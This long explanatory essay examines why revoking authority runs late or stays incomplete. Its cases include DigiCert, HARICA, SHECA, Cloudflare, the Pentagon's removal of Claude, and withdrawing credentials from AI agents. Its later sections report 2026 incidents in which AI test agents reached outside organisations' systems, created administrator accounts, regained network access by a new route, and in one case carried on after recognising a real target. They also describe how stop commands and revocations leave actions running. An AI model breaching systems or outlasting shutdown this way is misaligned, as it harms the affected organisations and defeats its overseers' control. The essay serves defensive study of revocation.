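| 30 July, 02:10 to 12:56 | DigiCert discusses the effect on critical services with browser makers and customers |
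| 30 July, 11:33 | DigiCert learns that a customer, Alegeus, has asked a court to stop the revocation |
| 30 July, 19:01 | DigiCert receives the court's order |
| 30 July, 19:52 | DigiCert decides to allow delays of up to 120 hours |
| 30 July, 22:36 | The original deadline passes |
| 1 August | DigiCert gives all customers until 3 August, unless they have already replaced their certificates |
| 3 August, 19:30 | DigiCert finishes revoking the website certificates |

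DigiCert's revocation took 117 hours from the notice to customers, or 137 hours from the preliminary report. DigiCert counts from when it has a list of the affected certificates, and admits that the rules are ambiguous about this. A commenter on the report objected that taking 20 hours to compile the list was itself a failure. DigiCert replied that only one team could access the data, and that it was not readily available when the problem came up.

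The court's order was a temporary restraining order, which forbids someone to act until the court can consider the matter properly. Alegeus, which runs websites where people access their healthcare accounts, got the order about 20 hours after receiving the notice. That figure is based on the times in *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a presentation to the CA/B Forum, the industry body that sets the deadlines.

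The order protected one customer, but nearly all the others got more time as well. DigiCert had been refusing every request for a delay, so it had no record of who had a good reason for one. It changed course on the evening of 30 July and asked customers with exceptional circumstances to describe them by email, telling the rest to expect revocation the following day (DigiCert, 2024). Requests came in faster than staff could judge them. DigiCert believes most customers probably didn't qualify, but by 1 August it had given up trying to work out which ones did.

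DigiCert had been discussing a delay for more than nine hours before it heard about the lawsuit, so the court was not solely to blame. DigiCert reported that the root cause was that 24 hours was too short for most customers to replace their certificates. Many had not seen the notice. Some thought the email was phishing, and others never logged in to the account where DigiCert had posted a banner.

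DigiCert's first list was also incomplete. After revoking the website certificates, it reported that another 1,308 certificates, used for signing and encrypting email, had the same fault. It finished revoking those on 9 August.

### Who pays for a delay

Alegeus argued that revocation on time would lock millions of people out of their healthcare accounts and expose the company to penalties and lawsuits, all over a mistake it had not made. It also argued that waiting a week would not harm DigiCert. Other customers ran telecommunications networks, cloud services and critical infrastructure. Google's Chrome team, which decides which certificate authorities Chrome trusts, agreed that these customers faced real difficulties.

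The extra exposure was also fairly small. Certificates could then last up to 398 days, and four more days was about 1% of that. Anyone who had used the flaw to get one might already have had it for months. Many browsers would not have detected a prompt revocation anyway.

That calculation leaves out the public announcement, which would have warned any such person to use the certificate while it still worked. It also leaves out everyone who might have visited an imitation site, because they had no part in the lawsuit or in DigiCert's calls with its customers. The CA/B Forum presentation also replies to Alegeus on contractual grounds. Industry rules require customers to accept that the certificate authority may revoke a certificate immediately when the rules require it.

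The delay probably did little harm, but I think it taught customers to expect extensions, which is more serious. DigiCert reports that the main obstacle for years has been that most organisations replace certificates by hand. An organisation that expects an extension has less reason to automate, so it will be no better prepared for the next mass revocation. If that revocation follows a theft of private keys, taking five days could be disastrous. The certificate authority also has a motive to grant extensions, since a customer whose website goes down may switch to a competitor.

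DigiCert told customers that, after talking to browser representatives, it was "in a position to delay revocations". The Chrome team said it had no authority to grant exceptions and expected certificate authorities to follow the rules. But it had also told DigiCert that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks, and that this delay alone would not lead to sanctions. A company under pressure could easily take that as permission to delay, even though the rule had not changed.

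One critic suggested that DigiCert should have revoked everything before telling customers. That would have left no time for a lawsuit, but it would have broken thousands of customers' websites at once over an error they had not made. Another proposed that DigiCert's contracts treat any lawsuit to block a revocation as a breach. DigiCert replied that it didn't think it could restrict people's right to use the courts. It also rejected a ban on issuing further certificates to customers who sued, saying this would conflict with Mozilla's draft policy.

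DigiCert made a more modest commitment to support ARI, a feature that lets an authority tell a customer's software to replace a certificate early. This helps only customers who have such software. According to Davidson, Mozilla has since gone further by requiring authorities to write plans for mass revocations, test them and have outsiders audit them every year.

### A forgotten task and a network freeze

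Authorities also miss deadlines when nobody objects to the revocation. *HARICA* (dzacharo, 2025), an incident report by the Greek authority of that name, concerns 43 email certificates with a fault that required revocation within five days. HARICA warned the holders and assigned the job to a specialist who would be on duty on the deadline, 27 January 2025. The specialist forgot, and colleagues assumed the job was done. HARICA noticed only on 31 January, when someone writing the report on the original fault couldn't find a revocation date. By then the holders had revoked eight certificates themselves. HARICA revoked the other 35 within 42 minutes, nearly four days late.

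This resembles Entrust's forgotten login, which also took minutes to remove once somebody knew about it. In response, HARICA now has staff enter a revocation date in advance. A program that runs every hour revokes whatever is still valid as the deadline approaches, even if staff have forgotten about it. Because a wrong entry could revoke many valid certificates by mistake, HARICA considered requiring a second person's approval before the program is activated.

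The Chinese authority SHECA had a plan of the kind Mozilla now requires, but had not tested it with the partners that resell its certificates. *SHECA* (wangjiatai, 2025) describes a fault affecting 6,920 certificates, which SHECA had promised on 8 October 2025 to revoke within five days. Under its plan, published that August, each partner was to have a script that checked daily for certificates due for revocation and requested replacements. On 9 October, SHECA told one partner, China Mobile Cloud, to run its script, and learned that the company had not yet scheduled the work to write one. The company then wrote the script in a hurry, but couldn't install it because a ban on changes to its systems during a large event had begun.

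Shortly after the deadline, 1,391 certificates, or 20%, were still valid, and 1,354 of these belonged to China Mobile Cloud's customers. SHECA asked "the community" for an extension to 21 October. A regular critic of late revocations replied that no such extension had ever existed, and that replacing a certificate before its revocation would count as an essential repair even under the freeze's rules. SHECA apologised for its wording and denied meaning to ask for an exemption. China Mobile Cloud finished updating the script at 3 a.m. on 14 October, less than seven hours after the deadline, so a single test in September might have avoided most of the delay.

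### Cloudflare's four missed credentials

Cloudflare responded quickly but incompletely to an intrusion in the autumn of 2023. The company runs a network that protects and speeds up other organisations' websites, and its employees log in through the identity provider Okta. An intruder who had broken into Okta took a token and used it to enter Cloudflare's systems on 18 October. In a post that month, Cloudflare said it had noticed the intrusion more than 24 hours before Okta notified it, identified its full scope and contained it. Okta told its customers about the breach on 19 October and shared guidance on replacing credentials, according to CRN's *Cloudflare Discloses ‘Limited’ Impact From Okta Breach*.

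The containment had a gap, as Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, later explained. Thousands of credentials had leaked through Okta. Cloudflare meant to replace them all but missed one token and three service accounts:

- a token that gave remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian system, which holds its internal wiki and bug reports
- an account with administrator rights over the bug reports
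- an account that could read source code
- an account for a separate environment on Amazon's cloud, with no sensitive data

Staff had left these four credentials alone because they believed that nobody used them. If that had been true, it would have been a reason to revoke them first. Revoking a credential can break a program that still needs it, as owners of leaked keys often fear, but deleting an unused one breaks nothing. Perhaps the team was thinking about replacement, which an unused credential doesn't need, though it still has to be revoked.

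The intruder began trying the credentials on 14 November, 27 days after the first intrusion, and got into the Atlassian system the next day. On 16 November they created an account there that looked like an ordinary employee's, to get back in if Cloudflare removed the first one. On 22 November they installed a program to control the server remotely. They also read bug reports about how Cloudflare replaces its secrets and how it responded to the Okta breach, so they could learn how the company had tried to shut them out.

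An automatic alert went off at 16:00 on 23 November, after the intruder had added the bug-report account to a group of administrators. The security team disabled that account at 16:35 and the invented employee's account at 17:23. The intruder's last known activity was at 10:44 the next morning, more than 18 hours after Cloudflare disabled the first account. Cloudflare removed the remote-control program at 11:59. The intruder had used the missed credentials to create two further ways in, which Cloudflare had to find and close separately.

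### What a tiny miss rate means

Prince and colleagues say only that "thousands" of credentials leaked, so the exact share missed in October is unknown. If 2,000 leaked, the four missed would be 0.2%. Cloud Security Alliance's *Cloudflare Hacked Following Okta Compromise* puts the failure at 4 out of more than 5,000, but the second number comes from a different operation, in which Cloudflare replaced production credentials as a precaution after the November intrusion.

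A company that replaced 99.8% of its stock of anything would normally be pleased. But an intruder who holds all the leaked credentials can try each one and needs only one that works. If a team misses each of *n* credentials independently with probability *m*, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

A team that has to revoke 2,000 credentials and misses 0.2% of them on average has about a 98% chance of missing at least one. To have a 95% chance of missing none, it would have to miss no more than about one credential in 39,000 on average. Few manual processes are that reliable, so a second check by a different method would probably help more than extra care on the first pass. Cloudflare might have caught the four credentials it missed by searching its logs for leaked credentials that still worked or had recently been used.

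The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, but one wrong belief produced all four of these. That is somewhat encouraging, because one better rule (revoke every leaked credential, used or not) would have fixed them all.

The harm from surviving credentials depends as much on what they can reach as on how many there are. The account on Amazon's cloud was of almost no use to the intruder. The other credentials gave access to the Atlassian system but not to Cloudflare's main network, and the intruder failed to get into several other systems, including a server in a São Paulo data centre. The intruder viewed 202 of 194,100 wiki pages and 120 of 11,904 source code repositories, and packaged 76 of those 120 repositories for download.

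The clean-up was far larger than the original job. Besides replacing the 5,000 production credentials, Cloudflare examined 4,893 systems, restarted every machine in its global network and sent the São Paulo equipment back to its manufacturers. The clean-up was Cloudflare's highest priority for over a month. This account is the company's own, but it is unflattering, and an independent investigation by the security firm CrowdStrike found no activity that Cloudflare had missed.

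### The order to stop using Anthropic's models

In 2026 the US government set out to withdraw a whole product, Anthropic's Claude AI models. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, used them for research and intelligence analysis, partly through Maven, a data platform run by the software company Palantir.

The dispute was over contract terms. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. The department wanted its AI contracts to allow any lawful use. A senior official told Axios that the prohibitions had considerable grey areas and that negotiating individual uses was unworkable (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).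 Anthropic maintained that without the prohibitions its models could end up in mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and refused the new terms on 26 February.

The next day, President Trump directed the federal government to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) quotes Hegseth as forbidding military contractors, "effective immediately", any commercial activity with Anthropic. After a formal determination on 3 March, the department's chief information officer ordered staff on 6 March to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, which set a deadline of 2 September.

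The military's dependence on Claude explains why an immediate ban came with a six-month phase-out. The official who spoke to Axios before the order had said that dropping Anthropic would require "an orderly replacement". The military was using Claude in operations in Iran, and Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to begin moving those operations to something else. The department evidently considered a sudden loss of the tool worse than several more months of the risk it had declared. The phase-out doesn't establish how serious that risk was, since an organisation can reasonably keep an unwelcome supplier while it looks for another.

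### Removal, and what stayed in use

In July the Air Force's research laboratory also told its contractors to find and remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026).

The Pentagon missed its deadline to stop using Anthropic's products by between one and five weeks. On 10 September, eight days after the deadline, its research chief, Emil Michael, estimated that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other companies' models, and said that everything on Maven had moved months before (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean account of the BBC report, attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several different systems.

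Although the order applied to the whole government, parts of it were moving toward new uses of Anthropic's models. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) mentions reports that the government was using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, and a judge noted in August that officials were discussing further collaboration on it. In early September, Curi's *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (2026) described the administration as not entirely aligned on the company.

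People can also still use a product elsewhere after it is removed from official systems. An official with access to the Pentagon's own AI platform told Vincent that they paid for Claude privately and finished in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. The remark suggests why some users might be tempted to take official data home, though it doesn't show that anyone did.

### Two courts, two laws

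Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because the government had used two different laws to declare it a supply-chain risk. In California, Judge Rita Lin halted the measures while the case was pending, then ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it proper notice and failed to follow the required procedure for the designation. She rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers argument and its claims against some agencies that had taken no lasting action.

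Lin also wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Her final order permanently blocks the wider measures but still allows the Pentagon to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the government on the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority held that the department had ample support for treating Claude in its systems as a national-security risk. It wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin had reached nearly the opposite view, because she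 thought that discussing sensitive new work with Anthropic was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws and measures. By mid-October 2026, the Pentagon had removed Claude and could keep it out of defence work, including contractors' work, while Lin's order blocked the broader campaign against Anthropic. The company said after the September ruling that it was considering further review, so neither outcome is necessarily final.

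### Dependence, inventory and law

| Withdrawal | Time allowed | Result | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiCert | 24 hours | 117 hours | Customers could not replace certificates in time |
| HARICA | Five days | Nearly four days late | Somebody forgot |
| SHECA | Five days | 20% still valid shortly after the deadline | A partner could not replace certificates in time |
| Cloudflare | None stated | Four credentials still worked after 27 days | A wrong belief about which credentials were in use |
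| Pentagon | 180 days | 188 to 213 days | Claude was built into several systems |

Three of the five withdrawals took longer because users still relied on the credential or product being withdrawn. They need a substitute first, so the withdrawal takes at least as long as the replacement, however fast the revocation itself could be. DigiCert could have revoked 83,267 certificates well within a day, but it took almost five days because it waited for customers to replace them.

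Waiting for everyone who depends on a credential is especially slow when there are many of them. If each of DigiCert's 6,807 customers had had a 99.9% chance of being ready within 24 hours, about seven would still have been late on average, and the chance of all being ready would have been roughly 0.1%. An authority with this many customers will therefore almost never meet its deadline if it revokes only when nobody will be harmed. It has to decide in advance whom it will wait for, but DigiCert had no way to tell urgent cases from ordinary ones until the requests were already arriving.

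Dependence is also easier to reduce before a crisis than during one. Automatic replacement does this for certificates. Michael said the Pentagon's reliance on a single AI model was a mistake, "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", and that the first priority was to have several. A second supplier costs money even when it isn't needed, and staff have to use it enough to know that it works. SHECA's untested script shows the risk of planning a substitute without testing it.

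With a poor inventory, a revocation can be incomplete without anyone knowing. The delays at DigiCert and the Pentagon were public, and people were working to end them. At Cloudflare, everyone thought the revocations were complete, so nobody was dealing with the four remaining credentials, which might have stayed valid for years if not for the intruder.

The lawsuits affected these withdrawals less than their prominence suggests. The restraining order covered one DigiCert customer, Alegeus, and the parties had settled by the time DigiCert finished revoking. Neither court in the Anthropic case required the Pentagon to keep using Claude. That litigation was mainly about how far the government could go beyond replacing a supplier. A court could still block a withdrawal completely in another case. The ease with which Alegeus got its order worried the industry, and the CA/B Forum presentation called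 it "an existential threat".

None of these cases shows what would have happened on a different schedule. Nobody knows how many hospitals or phone networks would have gone down if DigiCert had kept to 24 hours, because it never tried, and customers who wanted more time had an incentive to predict the worst. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that losing Claude had not hindered military operations. Sankar works for a contractor with an interest in the answer. Even if he is right, the smooth change could mean that the Pentagon needed much less than seven months, or that seven months of preparation made it smooth.

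## Withdrawing authority from an AI system

The Pentagon needed more than six months to stop using Claude because it had to replace a product. A firm that wants to stop one AI agent from paying the firm's bills has a smaller job, but it still has to find everything the agent can use. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose an action, carries out the action through other software, and shows the model the result. The model is a file of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn one text into another. The agent's credentials are usually stored in the program around the model, so removing the model does not revoke them.

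### How an agent holds authority

Suppose Ines's firm sets up an agent that reads incoming bills, compares them with orders and prepares payments. The firm, as the agent's operator, gives it two keys, one for the company that runs the model and one for the accounting system. Ines adds an app grant that lets the agent read her mail. When the agent asks a second agent to check a foreign tax number, it may pass on a token so that the second agent can open the bill. The second agent may then use the token to get further credentials.

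Apart from the key for the model, an agent has the same kinds of credential as Ines's work account, and some can keep working after others have stopped, as hers can. Many organisations also let agents borrow credentials. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), more than half of respondents said that their agents at least sometimes inherit access intended for people or other systems. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of 306 security executives, found that 21% of organisations use shared credentials or accounts with broad permissions for agents.

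A firm can't easily withdraw a borrowed credential from an AI agent alone. If the agent logs in as an employee, locking it out also locks out the employee. If it shares an account with the payroll program, revoking the account's key also stops payroll. Giving each agent its own identity avoids both problems. Okta, which sells software for this, recommends it.

Even when agents have separate identities, one agent may get the same permission from several others. Suppose the bill agent and an agent that books travel have both authorised a third agent to make payments. If the firm retires the booking agent, the payment agent should lose only the authority that the booking agent gave it. *VERA* (2026), a paper on delegation between agents, points out that the established methods for certificates revoke a whole credential and cannot revoke just one of the relationships it depends on. An operator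 with only those methods has to either revoke the payment agent's credential entirely or leave the booking agent's authorisation in place.

Delegation can also enlarge a permission. In an example from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), an agent allowed to buy one item delegates the job to two others, each with the same limit. Both obey it, and together they buy two items. To prevent this, the system has to route all the agents' purchases through a shared record and reserve the single purchase for one agent before that agent buys. The same record would help when the permission is withdrawn, because it would show which other agents hold part of it.

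### Four ways to turn off an agent

People who talk about turning off an agent may mean any of four acts.

| Act | Who can do it | What it ends | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking the agent's credentials | The operator or the services that issued them | New requests with those credentials | The agent, using any other credentials it has |
| Ending its app grants | The user, the user's employer or the service | New tokens for that user's account | Access through other users' grants and the operator's keys |
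| Stopping the running model | The operator or the model's provider | New decisions by that copy | Scheduled jobs, other copies and every credential |
| Withdrawing the model from service | The provider | New decisions by every copy the provider runs | Copies elsewhere and every credential |

The last two leave the credentials valid. If the provider retires the model behind Ines's agent, the firm can enter another model's name in the settings and keep using the same keys. This is convenient if the old model was merely outdated, but if the firm dropped it because an intruder was misusing the agent, the intruder may still have the keys.

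Revoking an AI agent's credentials leaves the model running, and it may look for another way to do its task. If the agent is misbehaving, it therefore makes sense to stop the model first, so that it can't use one credential to create another while staff are revoking them. If someone has stolen the agent's tokens, stopping the model doesn't help, because the thief can use them without it.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

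A provider can withdraw a model from service only if the weights stay on computers it controls. Some developers publish their weights, so anybody can download the file and run the model on their own machines. A running copy doesn't have to contact the developer. Taking down the download page doesn't affect the copies people already have or any further copies they make. Published weights are like the landlord's door key, because the developer grants access once, at release, and nothing later checks whether it still applies.

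An expiry date wouldn't solve this, because the software that checks the date would run on the user's own computer, and the user could remove it. The developer may be able to end the licence, which can make further use unlawful, but the file still works. The same applies to stolen weights.

Outsiders can't withdraw a model once its weights are published, but they keep some control over what a copy can reach. An agent built on the model needs credentials to read mail or move money, and the mail service and the bank can revoke those. It also needs a computer, and a company that rents one out can switch it off.

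### What a stop command leaves running

Suppose the bill agent sends the bank a payment order at five o'clock, to take effect at six. At half past five the operator cancels the agent's task, revokes its token and sees the program exit. The payment still goes out, because the bank had already accepted the order and doesn't check the token again. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a similar case and lists other things that can keep an agent's authority in effect after it should have ended, including timers, reservations, messages in transit and credentials the agent gave to others.

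They propose a barrier at the service that performs the action, to refuse anything that depends on the withdrawn authority. In their tests, a scheduled action still took effect in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only withdrew the authority centrally. The action did not take effect in the runs that also had the barrier. They used a small test suite without real outside services, so the results confirm the logic but don't show how often agents leave such actions behind.

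MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools, and A2A, a common protocol for connecting agents to each other, both treat cancellation as a request. Zhu and Wang accept this as necessary because remote work may already be impossible to undo, but they object to treating the reply as proof that authority has ended. Their system reports one of three results: the authority has ended, it has not, or nobody can tell, which includes cases where a service doesn't respond. The system can never report that authority has ended if a service offers no way to query or block pending work and that work never expires.

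Details that an operator never sees can also determine whether a cancelled action takes effect. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) reports tests of the stop controls in several frameworks, the toolkits that developers use to build agents. The same tool stopped cleanly when run one way in Python, but finished its action when run on a separate thread or in Node, a system for running JavaScript. When a framework paused for human approval, another action running alongside could finish during the pause, and a person who then clicked "reject" was too late to stop it. The frameworks differed in how they handled timeouts, which suggests that at least some of these faults are avoidable.

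An operator might instead withdraw a permission by telling the agent that it no longer applies. Many agents keep notes between tasks in a memory system, which marks outdated facts as invalid but doesn't delete them. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, loaded five such systems with a revoked policy and its replacement. None enforced the revocation by default, and agents that retrieved the revoked policy acted on it. A limit on payments therefore belongs in the accounting system, which can block a payment whatever the agent remembers.

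### Standards work on delegation

The standards that would let an operator cut off a whole chain of agents are mostly at an early stage. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) cites IETF drafts on agent certificates, agent identity, delegated authorisation and receipts for delegation, as well as the draft on global token revocation. Anybody can submit a draft to the IETF, so these drafts show interest in the problem but not agreement on a solution.

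According to *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, the OpenID Foundation has called revocation "largely unsolved" for chains in which an agent narrows its own token and passes it on without contacting the issuer. Passing tokens on this way is fast and works offline, but the issuer has no record of the new token and doesn't know whom to notify when it revokes the original.

Another proposal works much like a very short token lifetime. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes "heartbeat-bound" credentials, which an agent can use only while its parent keeps proving that it is active. If the operator cuts off the parent, the proofs stop and every agent below it loses access within a limited time. This avoids the long chains in which one credential's lifetime adds to the next. The drawback is presumably that these agents also lose access if the parent merely crashes.

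In *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), lawyers propose a contractual scheme in which revoking an agent's authority also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of agents further down the chain, whether or not the agent cooperates. A contract can settle who is liable for what the agent does afterwards, but each service still has to implement the revocation because a contract can't make a server refuse a token.

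### The theft of Drift's tokens

The largest case so far involving an AI agent's credentials was an ordinary theft. Drift, a chat agent from the software company Salesloft, answered visitors on other companies' websites. Many of those companies had given it app grants to the Salesforce accounts where they kept customer records. Intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account at some point between March and June 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, and later stole the tokens that Drift held for its customers.

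Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that these tokens were used from 8 August or earlier until at least 18 August. Larsen, an analyst at Google, told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens.

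The companies have not published how fast the revocation took effect. Larsen and colleagues give its date but not its time, and the last use they report came two days earlier. The two companies ended hundreds of customers' grants on one day, but some servers may have gone on accepting the tokens for a few minutes afterward.

A delay of minutes in revoking the tokens would have made no difference to at least one victim, Cloudflare. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the intruder entered its Salesforce account on 12 August and copied the text of its support cases on 17 August, in just over three minutes. Cloudflare saw no activity after that, and learned of the theft on 23 August, three days after Salesloft had revoked the tokens. In its notice of 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, as Krebs on Security (2025) points out, did not mention the stolen tokens.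 A customer who followed the notice would have had new tokens but little reason to check what the thieves had copied.

The copied text contained other credentials, which revoking Drift's tokens did not disable. Cloudflare searched the data stolen from it and found 104 of its API tokens, which customers had pasted into support messages. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse. In November 2025, intruders broke into Gainsight, another company whose software connects to Salesforce. More than 200 Salesforce customers may have lost data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gainsight breach compromises major tech firms’ Salesforce instances* (2025). TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* reports a hacker's claim that the group used secrets from the Drift theft. A criminal trying to build a reputation has reason to exaggerate, but the claim is plausible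 because Larsen and colleagues had concluded in August that the thieves were mainly after credentials.

The first revocation was also incomplete. On 28 August, Google found that the intruders had stolen tokens for Drift's email connection too and used them on 9 August to read mail in a few accounts. Google revoked those tokens eight days after the others. Salesloft had at first indicated that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were safe.

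The thieves used Drift's tokens directly, with scripts. Drift's AI chat agent played no part in the theft, so turning it off would not have stopped them.

### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In these cases the agents themselves were using the access, and the companies trying to end that access also ran the models. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026).

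| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents have unintended internet access |
| 26 June | Agents get administrator access to an internal software server |
| 27 June | Staff investigate an alert and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff take the server offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
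| 11 to 13 July | Agents have access to systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
| 19 July | A new alert starts an investigation, and OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Staff remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work with this family of models |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version, which it had missed |

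The agents had administrator access to the server for nine days in the first period. Eight of those days came after staff had noticed the activity and decided against stopping the test, so most of the delay came from that decision. The revocation on 5 July worked, but the agents were back on the internet by a different route three days later. This second period lasted about 12 days, until OpenAI blocked most of the test environment's network traffic on 20 July.

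OpenAI does not explain why its agents' access to Hugging Face ended on 13 July. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. When OpenAI contacted the company about the stolen credentials on 20 July, it had already replaced at least two of them. Hugging Face therefore closed part of the access before OpenAI knew about it.

Other agents could also reuse what the first ones left behind. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a separate test on 19 July in which a different model found leftover key material and used it to create a new administrator credential. Stopping every copy of the first model that morning would not have prevented this.

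Anthropic checked its own records after OpenAI's announcement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that staff began the review on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests that day. They reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. They notified the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything. A wider search later found a fourth incident, according to SecurityWeek.

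Anthropic does not say how long the access lasted in each run, but it describes how some of it ended. In one incident, the access depended on a file that the model had put online, and the hosting site's automatic checks removed the file after about an hour. In another, an experimental model concluded that the system it had entered was real, and stopped without being told to. An older model also recognised in four separate runs that its target was real, but carried on. In the fourth incident, the model tried to abandon its task before it reached anyone's system, but a flaw in the test prevented it from stopping.

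Any credentials the model had copied kept working after a run ended. Their owners had no reason to replace them until they heard from Anthropic, which could have taken three months for an incident in April. Anthropic reports no later use of the credentials.

### How much fits into sixteen minutes

Deleted Google API keys kept working for a median of 16 minutes in Aikido's tests. In that time, an agent that sends 4 requests a second can send 3,840, while a person who sends one every ten seconds can send 96. If the same share of requests succeeds for both, the agent completes 40 times as many. To limit the agent to 96 requests, the key would have to stop working within 24 seconds.

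A person with a script can also send 4 requests a second, and the theft of Cloudflare's support cases took three minutes without any AI. The agent's advantage is that it can read the results and decide what to try next, at any hour and without a break. Many agents can share one key and work in parallel, unless the service limits the rate of requests per key.

These counts matter for harm that builds up, such as copied records or computing charges. They matter much less if a single request can delete a database, because even a one-second window is then too long. The operator has to keep the agent from having permission to delete the database at all.

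### Reasons to expect a fast withdrawal

A dismissed employee can still try an old password from home, but a hosted agent can't make any new decisions once the provider stops answering its requests, because the provider has to run the model for each one. The provider can cut the agent off without knowing which credentials it holds or where its program is running. It can also cut off every copy of a hosted model, because all of them run on computers it controls.

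The 2026 incidents partly bear this out. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day its review began, and OpenAI began stopping its own within a day of the second alert. But OpenAI did not report the whole model family shut down until 23 July, and it found a last version it had missed on 29 July, ten days after that alert. OpenAI describes this version as little used and reports no harm from it. The delay occurred within a single company that had strong reasons to hurry. A provider can cut off only the copies it knows about, though it probably has a better list of where a commercial model runs, since it charges for the use.

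These were also tests, so stopping them inconvenienced only the companies' own researchers. Switching off a model during the working day would interrupt every customer who relied on it, so a provider might well hesitate, as DigiCert did.

An operator can be slower than a provider, depending on the method. Aikido's slow keys were for Gemini, so a firm that tries to stop an agent by deleting its Gemini key could wait 23 minutes. Stopping the agent's program is likely to be quicker, if the firm knows where it runs. In Okta's survey, 26% of the executives said they could revoke an agent's access within minutes and 55% within hours, while 5% said they couldn't identify or stop a rogue agent at all. These figures are the executives' own estimates. Fewer than half were confident they could identify all their agents, so the estimated times can apply only to the agents they know about.

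Other surveys suggest that operators lack a complete list of their agents. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found unknown agents in 82% of organisations. In that survey, 65% of organisations had had an incident involving an agent in the past year, compared with 47% in another Cloud Security Alliance study. The figures therefore probably depend a good deal on the wording and the sample. The second study found that detecting and responding to such incidents took hours or days. More than six in ten organisations have had to revoke or replace an agent's credentials because of a suspected leak, according to Identity Defined Security Alliance's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security*, so many operators have at least some practice in withdrawing an agent's access.

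Unlike a thief, an agent might also help withdraw its own authority by stopping when asked, listing the accounts it had opened and cancelling its pending jobs. The experimental model that stopped by itself is encouraging, but the older model that carried on shows why operators shouldn't depend on such help. Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents.

### Reasons to expect leaks

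Most of the ways that withdrawing authority can fail don't depend on the AI system resisting. Published weights keep working because people have copies. OpenAI's last model version kept running because staff had missed it. Credentials in stolen support messages work until their owners replace them.

Accounts that an agent has opened with outside companies are harder to close than accounts on the operator's own systems. OpenAI could remove the 22 administrator accounts within hours because they were on its own server. But OpenAI also describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an OpenAI model registered accounts with outside service providers and reused a token that another laboratory's agent had left in public. The operator has no list of such accounts and no administrator rights over them, so it has to find them in the agent's logs and ask each provider to close them. An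 agent may open an account simply because its task requires one, then leave it open when the task ends. The Cloud Security Alliance uses the term "retirement debt" for the permissions and credentials that agents keep after anyone needs them.

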